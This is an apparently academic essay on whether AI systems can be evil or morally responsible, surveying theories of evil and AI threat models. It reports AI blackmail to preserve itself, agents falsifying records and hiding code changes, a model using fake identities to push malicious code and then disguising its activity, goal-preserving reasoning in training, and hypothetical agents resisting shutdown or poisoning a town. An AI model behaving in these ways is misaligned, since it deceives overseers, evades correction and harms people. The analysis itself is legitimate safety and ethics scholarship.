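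In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) suggest that fine-tuning on harmful data also damages a model's ability to play distinct characters. They had models from four families answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing 100 different people, ten times each. GPT-4o gave the most extreme ratings on the scale 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 73% after fine-tuning on insecure code, and 48% after fine-tuning on secure code.

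Training on insecure code also lowered scores for how consistently a model answered the same question in the same role, by an average of 75%. Training on secure code lowered them by 60%, so much of the drop comes from fine-tuning in general. General knowledge scores showed no clear decline, which suggests that the models hadn't simply broken down.

We normally expect a motive to last long enough to explain more than one act. If a model's values change when someone repeats a question, it is hard to say what it wants. But Costa and Vicente measured this while the models were playing other people, so the models' values might be steadier when they answer as themselves.

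### Misalignment without harmful lessons

In all these experiments, the training data included something that could hurt people, even if only through a badly secured website. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, in five grades from slightly wrong to absurd. The share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% after training on the mildest mathematical errors to over 60% after training on the worst.

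The models gave wrong answers to open-ended questions but assigned a higher probability to the right answer in multiple-choice questions, so they still seemed to have the correct information. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues think the misalignment comes from this conflict between what a model states and what it believes.

They tested the idea with 12 facts on which the model held a firm view. One set of training examples told the model to assert a false version of the fact and never admit that it was false. A second set described a world in which the false version was true. The second set caused less misalignment for 11 of the 12 facts. With the first set, the more strongly the model still represented the truth after training, the more misaligned it was on Betley and colleagues' questions (correlation 0.96).

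So a model can become broadly misaligned without training on examples of people being hurt. It may be learning something closer to insincerity than to ill will. The results also fit the explanation that the model is inferring what kind of author it is meant to be, since someone who repeatedly says things they know are false is probably dishonest in other ways. "Belief" here means a pattern of probabilities and internal signals, which a supporter of the strict view would not count as belief.

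Some researchers measure evil more directly, by finding an internal direction that corresponds to it and adding or subtracting that direction as the model runs, which is called steering. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered a model's persona through just three of its attention heads, the components that move information between words. They define the "evil" persona as a system that seeks to harm people "out of malice and hatred" and gets satisfaction from human pain.

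A measure built on this definition would detect something like MALICE. It would probably miss the agents in SIDE EFFECT and MEANS, which feel no hatred and get no satisfaction from the poisoning. A low score for "evil" would therefore not rule out anything that Garrard, or Calder in his later work, would condemn. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found a related limitation when they taught models a false fact in two ways. Both methods produced about the same scores on eight such traits, including evil, although one made models considerably more misaligned.

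### Reading motives from conduct

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the word "motivation" about its own systems. In a 2026 post on its Alignment Science Blog, it describes agentic misalignment as a model pursuing "its own motivation" against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human colleague. Its earlier work found that leading models would resort to blackmail, corporate espionage and murder in invented scenarios.

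Anthropic later traced Claude's blackmail to internet text that portrays AI as evil and keen to preserve itself, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. The company says it has removed the behaviour from newer models. Learning the behaviour from stories doesn't mean Claude was only acting one out, since people also pick up real ambitions and hatreds from stories. The counterfactual test would be more informative. If Claude stopped blackmailing people once its survival was guaranteed, it was using blackmail as a means to survive; otherwise, acting out a story would be a better explanation.

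Anthropic's 2026 post also describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. The company argues that examples like these help developers measure similar failures and build safeguards. The examples don't show why the agents acted as they did.

Suppose an agent sends a false tip to a police site while working on a web task. A person who did this would probably want to mislead the police or amuse himself. The agent may have no aim concerning the police. If it was trying to complete the task and the form was in the way, a dummy form that went nowhere would have worked just as well, and the deception was a side effect. If it would have kept going until a real officer read the tip, it intended to deceive. The false tip alone doesn't show which is true. A habit of working around restrictions would be better evidence that the agent was persisting towards some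 goal, though it would look more like a missing barrier, in Morton's sense, than like malice.

A model's written reasoning may seem better evidence of its motives than its conduct is. For example, a model in training might write that its actions now will affect later models, and then act to protect goals it believes its developers want.

This has the structure of an intention, because the model links a present act to a later result that it favours. It resembles the goal preservation that Bostrom predicted in 2012, but the motive, if there is one, looks more like loyalty than ill will. The written reasoning doesn't prove that the model acted for that reason, since it might have done the same thing without the reasoning. Researchers could test this by assuring the model that training would leave its successors' goals unchanged and seeing whether it behaved differently.

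The same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model whose only goal was chemical output might protect that goal from correction just as carefully, and it would not need to hate anyone to do so.

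## Can an AI system be morally responsible?

On nearly every account of evil in the narrow sense, an AI agent that intentionally killed its operators would have done evil only if it was morally responsible for the killing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this requirement universally accepted for evil acts, though Floridi and Sanders's concept of artificial evil is an exception. On Calder's, Garrard's and Card's accounts, an agent can do evil without malice, but only if it is capable of moral responsibility.

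Having intentions isn't enough to make an agent morally responsible. Dennett, who set a low standard for having intentions, thought that every moral agent must be an intentional system but that many intentional systems are not moral agents. Spiegel (2024), in *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that AI systems could be like infants and complex animals, which pursue goals although nobody holds them morally responsible.

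### The usual conditions

According to Brey (2014), the standard conception of a moral agent is one that can reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong. Other people expect such an agent to meet moral standards, and the agent is responsible for what it does. Only rational adult human beings clearly qualify. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is evil only if the agent acts voluntarily, intends or foresees the victim's suffering, and has no moral justification. Card's theory requires only that someone could reasonably have foreseen the harm.

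The agents in SIDE EFFECT and MEANS foresee or intend grave harm without justification. Their moral responsibility then depends on whether they act voluntarily and can grasp the moral reasons against what they do.

One argument that machines don't act voluntarily is that they couldn't have acted otherwise, given their design and input. *Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) gives this as a reason why we feel no moral outrage at algorithms. But if the laws of physics fix everything that happens, people can't act otherwise either. Strawson thought that this possibility gives us no reason to stop blaming people, and Wilby extends the point to machines, since contempt is still contempt whatever caused it.

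A more useful test is whether the agent would have decided differently if the reasons had been different. Semler (2025) calls this ability regulative control in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. The agent in SIDE EFFECT would drop its plan if poisoning the river reduced output, but it wouldn't drop it to save any number of lives. It controls what it does, but moral reasons don't affect its decisions.

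Strawson also distinguished excuses from exemptions. Someone who misses an appointment because of a late train has an excuse, and we go on treating him as a responsible person. Someone with an insane delusion is exempt, at least for a while, and we think about how to treat or manage him instead of resenting him. If the grid system in MISTAKE is a moral agent, its ignorance may excuse it; otherwise, it is exempt.

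### Psychopaths and models that recite the rules

Psychopaths lack empathy, guilt and remorse, but they don't usually lack intelligence. They can report what other people consider right and wrong without feeling any conviction about it. Philosophers disagree about whether psychopaths know that their own acts are wrong.

The question matters because many philosophers think a legal test for insanity also settles whether someone is morally responsible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under this test, known as the M'Naghten rules, a defendant is insane if a disease of the mind kept her from knowing what she was doing or that it was wrong. A woman with schizophrenia who attacks her neighbour because she believes he is a demon would count as insane.

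Motivational internalists hold that anyone who believes an act is wrong must be at least slightly inclined not to do it, though they may do it anyway because they want something else more. If a psychopath has no such inclination against murder, an internalist concludes that he doesn't really believe murder is wrong and knows, at most, that it breaks a convention. Externalists think that knowing right from wrong takes only the intellectual ability to tell them apart, and psychopaths have that.

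The agent in SIDE EFFECT could give an excellent answer when asked whether it is wrong to poison a town, and then poison the town. An externalist can say that it knew it was doing wrong. An internalist will reply that if moral rules never influence what the agent does, it has only learned what people say about those rules, and so it isn't responsible.

Internalism has the awkward consequence of exempting from moral responsibility an agent that gives human welfare no weight, but not one that gives it a tiny weight and kills just as many people for the same small gain. It also fits badly with Garrard's theory, because a machine that has never been sensitive to moral reasons matches her description of an evildoer, yet a strict internalist would exempt it.

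Most language models are harder to classify, because moral considerations seem to affect what they do. A model that refuses a hundred dangerous requests and grants one looks more like a weak-willed person than a psychopath. But it may have learned only conventions. Most people think torture would be wrong even if the law allowed it. If a model stops refusing to help with torture once its operator says the rules no longer apply, it is treating the ban on torture as a convention, like the rule about which side of the road to drive on.

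An AI system's attempts to hide wrongdoing are also weak evidence that it knows it has done wrong. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes an incident that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed in August 2026. During a cyber-security test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to trick a software maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A person who hides what he has done usually knows that it was wrong. The model's cover-up shows at most that it could predict an objection, which psychopaths can also do.

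Semler suggests that psychopaths may be bad moral agents, who understand morality but don't act on it. If they aren't moral agents, that may be because they govern themselves poorly rather than because they lack empathy. An AI system that plans well and keeps to its plans doesn't have trouble governing itself, so it wouldn't be exempt from moral responsibility on that ground, even if it felt nothing.

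### Bad upbringings and training

In a 1987 paper, the philosopher Susan Wolf imagines JoJo, the son of a dictator who enjoys having innocent people tortured and executed. JoJo spends much of each day with his father, comes to share his values and grows up to torture people himself. Wolf argues that JoJo isn't responsible, because his upbringing left him unable to judge that torture is wrong. She compares people like him to psychotics, who can't make accurate judgments about the world.

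Applied to an AI system, Wolf's argument depends on whether training left the system able to recognise that an act is wrong. No AI model chooses its training, but that alone doesn't excuse the model. JoJo didn't choose his upbringing, but kind people didn't choose theirs either, so excusing him for that reason would excuse everybody.

An agent rewarded only for chemical output might be as poorly equipped as JoJo to tell right from wrong. A language model is usually better equipped, because JoJo learned mostly from one man, while the model learns from an enormous amount of human writing, including much that condemns torture and explains why. If a dictator trained such a model further to help his torturers, it would resemble a JoJo who had read widely in ethics before his father began teaching him, and it would be harder to believe that this JoJo couldn't have known better.

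The comparison fails in two other ways. We can say that JoJo's father corrupted a child, but a model has no character for its first training to corrupt. This may be a reason to pity JoJo more, but it doesn't affect Wolf's argument, which is about what JoJo can judge now. The second difference does affect it. An adult JoJo could meet an exile or read a banned book and slowly change his mind. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, points out that a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change when it produces an answer. An ordinary model therefore can't outgrow its training through experience unless its developers train it again.

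Fine-tuning is closer to the case of Robert Alton Harris, a murderer whom the philosopher Gary Watson discussed in another 1987 paper. Family members said Harris had been an affectionate, good-hearted boy until an abusive mother and harsh treatment in corrections facilities made him malicious. Similarly, the models that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned on insecure code had behaved much better before that training.

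Watson asks whether there is any point in resenting someone like Harris. He thinks Harris's evil consists partly in "being beyond the boundaries of the moral community". But Wilby notes that being outside that community also excuses a small child. Watson concludes that we can't consider the whole of such a life and still blame the man without ambivalence.

We might feel less ambivalent about a fine-tuned model, because there is less point in blaming it. When we blame someone, we normally want a response, such as remorse, an apology or better behaviour. A chatbot can write an apology and show no trace of it in the next conversation. Engineers can retrain it, but in Strawson's terms they are then treating it rather than blaming it. If a model remembered a criticism, accepted it and acted differently for that reason, blaming the model would make more sense.

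### Ignorance and looking away

JoJo knows what he is doing to his victims and is mistaken only about whether it is wrong. The grid system in MISTAKE doesn't know that the line is faulty. This factual ignorance excuses the system unless it is the system's own fault. The system would be at fault only if, at some earlier moment, it had reason to check the line and could have done so, but didn't. If engineers decided in advance which readings it would receive, any fault is more likely to be theirs.

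Self-deception makes ignorance culpable, and Calder saw it in people who seem banal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a self-deceiver at first notices when he turns his attention elsewhere, even if he doesn't notice the overall pattern.

An AI system could do something similar. Suppose the agent in charge of a chemical plant checks the town's water whenever it expects a clean reading, and skips the check whenever a bad reading would rule out its plan. This pattern would be hard to explain unless the agent had some information about the likely result and was avoiding confirmation. If it is a moral agent, its ignorance of the poisoning would then not excuse it.

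### Accountable without being responsible

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, avoid most of these problems by defending what they call "mind-less morality". They count something as an agent if it changes state in response to its surroundings (interactive), can change state without a stimulus (autonomous), and can change the rules by which it changes state (adaptable). Whether a system qualifies depends on which of its features we consider. For example, a spam filter may seem adaptable to a user but look like a fixed procedure to a programmer who can see its learning rule.

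They then define good and evil agents by a threshold. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold, and evil if any of them violates it. If the threshold is no deaths from power cuts, the grid system in MISTAKE is evil, even if its ignorance is innocent. This definition is stricter than their 2001 proposal, which counted an agent as evil only if most of its actions or intentions were evil.

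Véliz reports that in the same paper they hold an agent to be *accountable* for a good or evil outcome if it is the source of that outcome, and *responsible* only if it also has "the right intentional states". Véliz objects that morality consists of evaluating agents, so it makes no sense to identify a moral agent without treating it as responsible.

Part of the disagreement is verbal, because many philosophers use "accountable" to mean something much more demanding. Wilby draws on David Shoemaker, who distinguishes three ways of being responsible. An act is attributable to someone if it reflects what they deeply care about. They are answerable for it if they chose it from among alternatives, and accountable for it if blaming them would be fitting. Wilby thinks a self-driving car could be answerable for swerving onto the pavement instead of braking, without being accountable for it.

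AI systems can already be accountable in Floridi and Sanders's sense, which means being the source of a harm. Accountability helps us decide which system to correct or switch off, but it isn't enough for evil in the narrow sense. For an AI system to be responsible, Floridi and Sanders would also require it to have the right intentional states.

### Moral zombies

In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a person and behaves like one, but has no experiences. Véliz argues that algorithms are moral zombies in a limited sense, because they do some of what moral agents do but feel nothing. Moral agents act for reasons, and she thinks a reason has to matter to the agent, but nothing matters to a being without feelings. A robot that offers to carry someone's heavy groceries has no idea what aching arms feel like, so in her view it responds to the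 person's discomfort as an instruction rather than as a reason to help.

Some of Véliz's supporting claims fit the algorithms of 2021 better than current models. She writes that we can't persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and can only programme it. People now often get a language model to change its answer by arguing with it. Véliz could reply that the argument is just another input, and that this doesn't affect her main claim, which is about feeling.

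Her verdict could change if AI systems became sentient, meaning able to feel pleasure and pain, which she thinks may require some kind of body. More computing power would not be enough. Sentience might not be enough either, since psychopaths are sentient and she doubts that they are full moral agents. An AI system might also need emotions such as guilt and compassion.

Semler disagrees and argues that a robot without consciousness could be a moral agent if it had four capacities:

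- **Intentional action.** This takes beliefs, desires and intentions, which people often have without feeling anything. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything.
- **Moral concepts.** A robot could know that people want to avoid pain, that causing it is bad and how it changes what they do. It would lack only the knowledge of how pain feels.
- **Responsiveness to moral reasons.** A robot that believes it is right to help a stranger, wants to do what is right and therefore helps is acting for a moral reason.
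- **Moral understanding.** This involves being able to explain why an act is wrong and to apply the explanation to new cases.

Véliz's best reply is that people can understand a kind of suffering they haven't had because they have suffered in some way. Semler admits that the people in her examples are generally conscious, so the examples can't refute this. But she asks how a little experience could help so much. Feeling ordinary sadness isn't enough to understand depression, and someone who has felt only sadness may need to learn about depression from others. If people can learn the moral importance of depression from others, Véliz has to explain why a machine couldn't learn the moral importance of pain.

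Semler's argument seems stronger for giving AI systems obligations than for blaming them. A system that knows what pain does to people, and can act on that knowledge, has what it needs to avoid hurting them. But Véliz points out that if a robot didn't value freedom, locking it up would be punishment only in appearance, and Semler accepts that some ways of praising a robot would be inappropriate if it couldn't enjoy them.

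Véliz also worries that blaming machines would let their makers escape blame, but this isn't evidence that machines can't be responsible.

Semler doesn't think simple chatbots are moral agents, and she expects the four capacities to be difficult to build. On her account, a machine that had them would be a moral agent even if it felt nothing.

### Purposes of its own

Dai describes a mechanistic view of agency, on which an agent represents its surroundings, has goals and acts on them. A language model arguably fits this description, because its weights and the current text serve as representations, its prompt and fine-tuning supply goals, and it acts by writing. Dai still denies that such a model is responsible, using three conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book *Group Agency*. A responsible agent must face a morally significant choice, be able to judge the options and control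 which one it takes. Dai thinks language models often fail the third condition, because they can write that one action is better than another without being able to perform either.

That objection was stronger in April 2024, when Dai's paper appeared, than it is now. AI agents today send messages, run code and change files. In the incident that Fourie describes, Mythos 5 acted to deceive a maintainer rather than only writing about it.

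The volitional view, which Dai takes from the philosopher Charles Taylor, is harder to satisfy. A person who refuses to do something cowardly because she wants to be courageous is choosing what kind of person to become. Taylor calls this strong evaluation. He also thinks that agents have purposes of their own, while a machine's purposes belong to its users. If one person uses a program to calculate a payroll and another uses the same program to calculate digits of pi, the machine is doing something different each time only because its users have different purposes.

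Developers can now train a model to judge its own answers against written principles. Dai accepts that this might resemble strong evaluation, but argues that the model's purpose is still not its own, because people wrote the principles.

The objection is too broad, because if an outside origin made a purpose borrowed, few people would have purposes of their own. JoJo's values came from his father, and most people get their ideals from parents, teachers and books. Dai could answer that people make an ideal their own by choosing to live by it. But then the origin of a model's principles doesn't matter, and we need to know whether a model can make a similar choice.

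On Dai's account, greater capability wouldn't make an AI system morally responsible. The system would need purposes of its own and a concern for what it becomes. Dai also thinks no experiment can confirm or rule out strong evaluation, so if a system did come to have it, we might never find out.

### The analogy with corporations

People already blame some agents that aren't human. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List argues that corporations, courts and states are agents in their own right, because we can't make sense of what they do without attributing beliefs and goals to them, as strategists did with the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. List thinks that if we need a property to explain something's behaviour, we have provisional grounds for believing the property is real. Some AI systems qualify as agents on this view, while a random crowd of pedestrians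 doesn't, because calling the crowd an agent explains nothing. List tentatively concludes that these AI systems could also be responsible under certain conditions, as corporations could.

Managers and philosophers of business need not accept that corporations are responsible at all. Fourie recounts a dispute in which Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisational chart and decision rules turn individuals' acts into a corporate decision. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the company's members, and that the company has intentions only in an "as-if" sense.

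Even if French is right, an AI system differs from a corporation, which, as Semler observes, has conscious members. When the public condemns a company for poisoning a river, its directors can understand the accusation, feel ashamed and change the company's rules. An AI system has no members who could do this. Its developers could respond in a similar way, but they are not part of the system.

List doesn't require consciousness for responsibility, though he thinks it might give a system a stronger moral status. Whether he would consider a system responsible depends on how developers design it. He says regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they function as moral agents, not just as intentional ones, or if somebody else takes on the liability. The agent in SIDE EFFECT is intentional, but it shows no sign of the normative reasoning that a moral agent would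 need.

### Moral and legal agency

Fourie thinks much of the debate fails to distinguish moral agency from legal agency, the capacity to create rights and duties through one's own actions. A newborn baby, for example, has legal rights but not legal agency, so it can't sign a contract. Fourie combines the distinction between moral and legal agency with two others, between individuals and collectives and between humans and non-humans, and rates how widely scholars accept each combination.

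| Type of agent | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| Individual human | Conventional: a typical adult | Conventional: an adult who signs contracts |
| Human collective | Contested: a nation blamed for an atrocity | Contested: joint authors liable for libel |
| Non-human collective | Contested: a corporation | Conventional: a corporation |
| Individual non-human | Controversial: an AI system | Controversial: an animal or an AI system |

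Fourie leaves open whether the law should recognise some AI systems as agents. The case for recognition would be strongest for a capable system that persistently acted on its own, in ways that people found hard to detect and couldn't trace to a particular human decision. If the law recognised such a system, its developers and owners would remain responsible alongside it.

However, legal agency wouldn't make an AI system capable of evil. A legislature could pass a law that let the agent in SIDE EFFECT own property and face lawsuits, but the agent would be no better able to understand why it shouldn't poison a town.

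Fourie calls the standard for moral agency particularly high and thinks it unlikely that any AI technology meets it, but he doesn't specify what would. To judge when an AI would meet the standard, we have to decide whether a moral agent must be able to feel, as Véliz believes, or needs only Semler's four capacities.

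## What each account implies for threat models

A threat model describes how harm could come about, so that people can decide what to guard against. Someone who expects a hateful machine will take different precautions from someone who expects an obedient one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how the AI laboratory Google DeepMind groups the risks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work. The paper groups risks that call for similar safeguards, so it sorts them partly by "which actor, if any, has bad intent". The last column below applies the paper's definitions to the six test cases.

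| Group | What happens | Main driver | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | ORDERS |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | SIDE EFFECT, MEANS, MALICE |
| Mistakes | The system causes harm without knowing that it will | The world is complex | MISTAKE |
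| Structural risks | Many people, organisations or systems interact, and changing any one of them would not have prevented the harm | Incentives and culture | NO SINGLE CAUSE |

MISTAKE closely follows an example from Shah and colleagues, in which an agent burns out a power line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. They say that their groups overlap and don't cover everything, and ORDERS can be a case the groups miss. If the regime built the agent itself, the official and the developer want the same deaths, so the killings meet the definition of neither misuse nor misalignment.

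Shah and colleagues distinguish misalignment from mistakes by whether the system causes harm "knowingly". In a footnote, they say they are using a "very expansive notion" of knowledge. It includes biases that a model picked up in training, and even cases where training taught the model to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. A lending system that unfairly rejects applicants from a minority group could therefore count as knowingly harming them, even if it couldn't report its own bias.

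Under this definition, a harm is misalignment if its cause lies in the system or its training, because someone could in principle find the cause by examining the system. If the cause lies in the surroundings, the harm is a mistake. One example given with the definition is a normally funny joke about death, told to a user who is at a funeral that nobody has mentioned to the AI.

Engineers can sensibly draw the line here, but it doesn't show how culpable a system is. Misalignment in this sense covers everything from malice, the most culpable mental state, to sincere error, one of the least. We wouldn't normally say that a bank clerk with an unconscious prejudice knowingly discriminates. So when a safety researcher calls a system misaligned, or even an adversary, it doesn't follow that the system wants to hurt anyone.

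### The six cases under five accounts

The next table shows what each account implies if each system can be morally responsible and has the states of mind described in its case. Arendt never defined evil acts, so her column shows only whether her description of thoughtlessness fits the case. The table omits Floridi and Sanders because their concept of artificial evil doesn't involve condemning anyone.

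| Case | Kekes: malevolence | Calder: unworthy goal | Garrard: silenced reasons | Arendt: thoughtlessness | Card: inexcusable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISTAKE | No | No | No | No | Yes, if someone had no excuse for missing the fault |
| SIDE EFFECT | No | Yes, if the plant couldn't reach full output without the poisoning | Yes, if the agent gave the town's welfare no weight at all | Yes, if the agent could have reflected on its plan and didn't | Yes |
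| MEANS | No | Yes, if finishing the task wasn't worth the operators' lives | Yes, if their lives should have silenced the task, as with an audit | Yes, if the agent could have reflected on the killing and didn't | Yes, unless the task was a good enough moral reason to kill |
| ORDERS | No | Yes | Yes, if the agent gave the victims' lives no weight at all | Yes, if the agent could have questioned the order and didn't | Yes |
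| MALICE | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the model feels the force of the reasons to stop | No, because she distinguished sadists from the thoughtless | Yes |
| NO SINGLE CAUSE | No | No | No | Yes, if the people in charge never ask what the systems do together | Yes, if a regulator culpably allowed it or, on the 2010 wording, if the practice is indefensible |

If the systems can't be morally responsible, only the conduct of the people involved, such as the official in ORDERS, is left to judge.

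Philosophers disagree most about SIDE EFFECT and MEANS, which Shah and colleagues group with MALICE. These classifications don't conflict, because the philosophers' is about condemnation and Shah and colleagues' is about safeguards. The philosophers didn't offer their theories of evil as lists of dangers, and Kekes didn't claim that only malevolent agents are dangerous. But someone who accepts one of these theories may look for danger in the same cases they would call evil, and each theory would lead them to overlook some dangers.

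### Hostility and missing restraint

Someone who equates evil with malice would test an AI system for hatred, cruelty and enjoyment of others' pain. Those tests might catch the model in MALICE, but the agents in SIDE EFFECT and MEANS would pass them. The tests could also wrongly flag a model that writes convincing villains at a novelist's request.

Under an account based on indifference, an examiner would look for what a system's goals leave out, for example by offering it a choice between a harmless plan and a harmful one that serves its goal slightly better. The same test would check whether an indifferent AI would leave people alone, a hope that *But why would the AI kill us* rejects.

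A search for indifference could miss an agent that does care. In one of Shah and colleagues' examples of misalignment, an AI system helping to plan a city decides that every neighbourhood should have the same layout, so it fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints. It knows that most people wouldn't like the plan, but believes they would agree "if they knew better".

Like a paternalistic official, this planner deceives people and overrides their decisions for what it takes to be their own good. It could do great damage if it had more power than a city planner. Checking for malice or indifference would not reveal the problem, because the planner has neither.

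### When obedience is the danger

In ORDERS the agent does exactly what its user wants. Arendt's account points to this kind of danger, because Eichmann's obedience made him useful to the regime. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) define alignment as getting a system to try to do what its designers or users want, and argue that the danger could grow as developers get better at it. An aligned AGI would work towards terrible outcomes if the people it served had "thoughtless or even malicious goals".

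The argument starts with a dilemma. A misaligned AGI might take power from everybody, because power is useful for almost any goal, while an aligned one might help a few people take power from everybody else. A would-be dictator needs an aligned system, because he can't carry out a long plan with one that won't reliably follow it.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung then ask whether the dilemma is unavoidable. If an AGI is aligned with a group of people, its members can use it against people outside the group, whose interests it gives no weight. But this argument no longer works if the group includes everyone whose interests matter morally, because nobody is left outside. So alignment does not, by definition alone, lead to misuse.

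They still think that many current techniques make misuse more likely in practice. Training a model to be helpful and honest makes it more willing to pass on dangerous information. Developers also train models not to give harmful answers, but users find ways around this training, and anyone who can fine-tune the model can remove it cheaply. Some safety researchers want AI systems to be corrigible, meaning that people can correct them or change their goals, but whoever gains control of such a system can change its goals too.

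One reply is that a very capable agent with the goal of resisting misuse would usually succeed. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this but doubt that developers will reliably build such agents. Customers want an assistant that does what they ask, and training might make a system controllable without making it good at resisting misuse.

The reply also has a problem that Arendt's account does not solve. An agent that decides for itself which orders to obey might refuse to kill dissidents, but it might also decide that its operators are wrong to shut it down, as the agent in MEANS does. A possible compromise is an agent that may refuse to take part in something but may not deceive, obstruct or attack anyone to prevent it. This agent would refuse to compile the official's list but would let the official switch it off.

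An AI system that only refused harmful orders would do less than Anton Schmid, whom Arendt admired for rescuing people, but its refusal could still matter a great deal. Regimes have always needed many people to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. Refusals can also spread, as they did in Milgram's experiment. A thousand copies of one compliant model would probably include no dissenters to set an example.

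A threat model that guards only against obedience would leave out MEANS and MALICE, because those systems act against or without instructions. It would also miss an agent that reflects on what it is doing, fully understands it and does it anyway.

### Harm that nobody aims at

Card's account draws attention to foreseeable harms, including those a practice causes when it works normally. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung note that dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents neglects such harms. For example, two armies may each build autonomous weapons because each fears the other will.

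Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a much larger harm of the same kind. They argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI systems. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. Pay for labour has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century.
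2. AI becomes cheaper and better than people at most of that work. Firms that keep people in charge lose to firms that don't.
3. Institutions that no longer need people have less reason to serve them. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits can afford to ignore its citizens.
4. The losses reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion in favour of more automation.
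5. People lose the ability to influence what happens. In the worst case they can't afford to live, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

No step in gradual loss of control requires an AI system to want harm, or even to disobey. Each system could do just what its owner asked, which is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual systems won't be enough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), which classifies risks partly by intent, lists gradual loss of control as unintentional. It traces a path from widespread use of AI to mass unemployment, and then to people being unable to pay for basic needs. NO SINGLE CAUSE shows the same pattern on a smaller scale.

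The third step seems the most open to doubt. Governments that live on oil revenue also depend less on their citizens' work. Many are autocracies, but Norway, which was a democracy before it found oil, has remained one. So institutions that people set up while they still have influence may last. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its army, courts and hospitals, whereas in the scenario AI could do those jobs too.

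*Gradual Disempowerment* also depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technical progress as an assumption they share.

If people can no longer afford food, the harm is plainly intolerable in Card's sense. But Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, *relative disempowerment*, in which people stay rich while losing their say over the economy. They might live on investments or government payments while most economic activity served purposes unrelated to them.

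Card's theory may not count people's loss of influence as an evil, because they can live tolerable lives without much of it. Her 2002 definition includes serious risks to a tolerable life, though, so she could count the loss as an evil because it leaves people dependent on institutions with little reason to keep supporting them. But anyone who waited for clearly intolerable harm before acting would act too late, because by the time people were going hungry, they would already have lost the votes, wages and bargaining power they needed to change course.

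### Does ill will matter to safety?

Many of these scenarios could end in catastrophe without malice on anyone's part. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung compare a misaligned AGI to superintelligent aliens with unknown goals who are on their way to Earth. The aliens might be peaceful, but people need very particular conditions to live well, so most goals that such powerful beings could have would be bad for us.

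An indifferent agent can also act like an enemy, lying to its overseers or resisting shutdown when this serves its goal. Monitoring and access limits help against such an agent for the same reasons they help against a malicious one, so on this view, asking whether the system hates us is a distraction.

But the two kinds of agent differ in when they stop doing harm. An indifferent agent does harm only as far as the harm helps it or is easier to do than to avoid. The agent in SIDE EFFECT would keep the river clean if the company gave it a large enough bonus for doing so, but no such bonus would work on the model in MALICE. An indifferent agent that took over the world might kill everybody, but it would seldom have a reason to keep people alive in pain. A malicious agent would have a reason, and many people would consider that fate worse than extinction.

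*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) is mainly about malicious people. Althaus and Baumann call someone malevolent who scores very high on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. Their main examples are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. After the 1944 plot to kill him, Hitler had the plotters' executions filmed, and his minister Albert Speer recalled that Hitler watched the film over and over.

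Althaus and Baumann worry that advanced technology could let a sadistic ruler cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. They imagine a Hitler or Stalin who has an aligned AGI and can live forever by copying his mind onto a computer. Past dictators died or lost wars, but nobody would be left to restrain this one.

They admit that the evidence for some of their claims is fairly weak. Political instability and extreme ideologies may explain past atrocities better than the leaders' personalities do, and historians may be quicker to see cruelty in leaders who did great harm. These doubts make it less certain how much malevolence contributed to past wars and massacres. They matter less for the argument about the worst case, which assumes only that someone with unlimited power who enjoys suffering would cause more of it than someone who doesn't.

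Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a similar motive in machines in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*. They define spite as wanting to frustrate what others want, for its own sake, at least under some conditions. By this definition, a vengeful agent is spiteful even if it is harmless to anyone who hasn't crossed it. Spite makes an agent want to cause harm, and it also makes it harder for agents to settle a dispute peacefully.

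Some invented numbers illustrate the second effect. Two agents are in a dispute over resources worth 10. If they fight, they destroy 4, and each has an even chance of winning the remaining 6, so each can expect to get 3. Suppose an agent values an outcome at its own share minus *s* times the other's share, where *s* measures its spite. It will then accept a share *x* rather than fight only if

x − s(10 − x) ≥ 3 − 3s, which means x ≥ (3 + 7s) / (1 + s).

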